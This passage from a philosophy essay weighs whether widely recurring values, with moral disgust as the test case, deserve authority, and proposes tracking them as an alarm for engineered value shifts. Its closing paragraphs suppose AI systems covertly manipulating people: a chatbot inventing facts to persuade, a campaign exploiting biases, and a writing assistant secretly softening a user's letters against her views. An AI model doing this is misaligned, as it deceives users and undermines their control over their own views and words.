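Disgust is a useful test case because it is a strong candidate for a natural influence on norms, and philosophers have argued directly about its moral authority. Nichols's etiquette study suggests that disgust helped some rules last for centuries. The bioethicist Leon Kass goes further and treats it as a source of moral knowledge. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he argued that repugnance reveals deep values and that people who no longer feel it lack a kind of wisdom.

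The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is among the best-known critics of this view. As Clark and Fessler summarise the debate, Nussbaum thinks that anger and guilt have a proper place in moral and legal judgment but that disgust and shame do not. Other critics add that disgust is too easily triggered and leads people to see others as less than human. The philosopher Daniel Kelly considers this risk too great even when the cause is just. Bloom compares moral judgments based on disgust to a coin toss, and thinks that society would lose little if people stopped feeling moral disgust.

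Clark and Fessler defend disgust against these charges. They point out that people also feel it towards hypocrisy, betrayal and racism, and that it has helped campaigns against smoking. They also think the evidence is weak that disgust in particular dehumanises people. In one experiment, researchers divided people into arbitrary groups, and those made to feel disgust linked the other group more strongly with animals. But participants who had not felt this disgust also made the link to some degree, and later work found that anger and fear contribute to it too.

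They also suggest that moral disgust works as an effective, low-risk way to enforce norms. Someone who shows disgust and keeps her distance from a wrongdoer is less likely to end up in a fight than someone who confronts him in anger, but she still lets everyone else know that she disapproves. If enough bystanders do this, they learn that they agree with each other, and the wrongdoer learns that a large group might act against him.

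Disgust is also, in Clark and Fessler's term, "norm-neutral". It once supported American laws against interracial marriage, and today many Americans feel disgust at those laws. Feeling disgust shows that a person is committed to a value but doesn't show whether the value deserves that commitment. Clark and Fessler therefore reject Kass's view as firmly as Nussbaum's supporters do, but the two sides disagree about whether disgust is a good tool.

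Neither view gives the baseline proposal much support. If Nussbaum is right, norms that succeed because of disgust are suspect for that reason. If Clark and Fessler are right, disgust could strengthen almost any norm, so we learn very little from its support for a particular one. Only something like Kass's position would give such a norm authority, and the history of interracial marriage counts heavily against that position.

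Clark and Fessler make one argument that could help the proposal. They say that although any emotion can go wrong, emotions generally go right, which is why humans kept them throughout their evolution. But this confuses what was useful in evolution with what is morally right. Evolution would have preserved disgust if it helped people avoid disease and join winning coalitions, even if it harmed the people they avoided. Clark and Fessler's defence of disgust is more convincing where they point to causes that readers can judge for themselves, such as opposition to racism, but in those cases the emotion gets its value from the cause.

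### Evidence, limits and alarms

None of these arguments shows that a value deserves respect simply because it is an attractor. Attractors could still have a more modest use in moral thinking. If so, the question is how much they contribute on their own and how much depends on reflective endorsement, the philosophers' term for people's approval of a value after considering its causes, its effects and the alternatives.

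An attractor might count as evidence in favour of a value, though people could still overrule it. If nearly every society praises the return of favours, anyone who calls reciprocity a vice should have to explain what everyone else has missed. This seems sensible, but the strength of the evidence depends on why the norm recurs, so people need to look for that explanation before using it to decide whether to keep the norm. A norm that recurs because it solves a practical problem probably meets a need that most of us would recognise on reflection, whereas recurrence is no evidence for a norm if it recurs because it is easy to remember.

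Street describes a view on which a value's moral authority comes almost entirely from reflective endorsement. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of her judgments would survive when she tests them against one another. Attractors influence the judgments she starts with, but not which ones survive. A realist would object that reflection only discovers moral truth and doesn't create it. In practice, though, the realist also has to rely on reflection to decide which recurring values to trust.

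A second use is to estimate which values people can sustain. A moral code that nobody can teach successfully is not much use, however admirable it may be. The example of the norm about lying shows what such a limit might look like. Suppose that a community wants to keep the strict norm at 90% although its members drift towards 25%:

| Switching probabilities (to strict, to lenient) | Strict share after one round without extra effort | Members to win back each round |
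|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.01, 0.03 | 87.4% | 2.6% |

Both communities have the same attractor, but keeping the strict norm takes ten times as much effort in the first. So it matters how strongly people are drawn away from a value, as well as where they end up. Even a strong pull usually makes a value harder to maintain rather than impossible. Missionaries taught even the doctrine of the Trinity, and if Huemer is right about human biases, every liberal society constantly works against its members' inclinations.

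Reflective endorsement isn't all that matters in this case. The first community would have to win back 26% of its members each round however sincerely they approved of the strict norm, and anyone who cares about the result should take this into account. But the community can't learn from the figures whether the effort is worthwhile. People might reasonably make that effort to prevent slavery but not to prevent white lies. The figures also depend on how people teach, so the limit might move if a community starts giving its children better reasons.

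The third use is as an alarm. If people's values suddenly move away from where human transmission was leading, someone should find out whether a government, a company or an AI system is responsible. This use doesn't require assuming that the attractor is good, and it needs only a record from earlier years, not a natural baseline.

Such an alarm would produce both false positives and false negatives. Reformers can set it off by moving a society away from its usual values through honest argument, so an investigator would have to look at how they did it before deciding whether anything was wrong. An AI campaign that exploited a bias, like the imagined one against purple berries, could go unnoticed because it moved people towards an attractor.

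When a change in values raises concern, people have to decide whether the influence behind it was acceptable. One test is whether they still approve of the change after learning what caused it. Someone who learns that a chatbot persuaded her with accurate information about animal suffering may be glad of it, but she probably won't be if the chatbot invented the information. This reflective endorsement matters a great deal in judging the influence, but it may not settle the question, because a person might come to approve of a new value and still object that nobody should have had the power to give it to her in secret.

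Endorsement also has a weakness, because an AI system that changes people's values may change how they reflect on those values. If people ask the same system whether its influence was good for them, their approval is little evidence that it was. This is Street's problem of contaminated tools again, but it is less severe here because people can compare the system's answers with their own records, other people's advice and the views of those who haven't used it. Records of how people used to transform a norm could also help, since they might show a change that nobody remembers making.

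Someone who objects to an influence does not need to show that her own values are natural. Suppose the woman who opposes all lying discovers that a writing assistant has been softening her letters to her children, so that they seem to permit white lies. Most people might have softened the advice the same way, and her children might eventually have done so themselves. She would still have a good complaint, because the letters no longer expressed her view.
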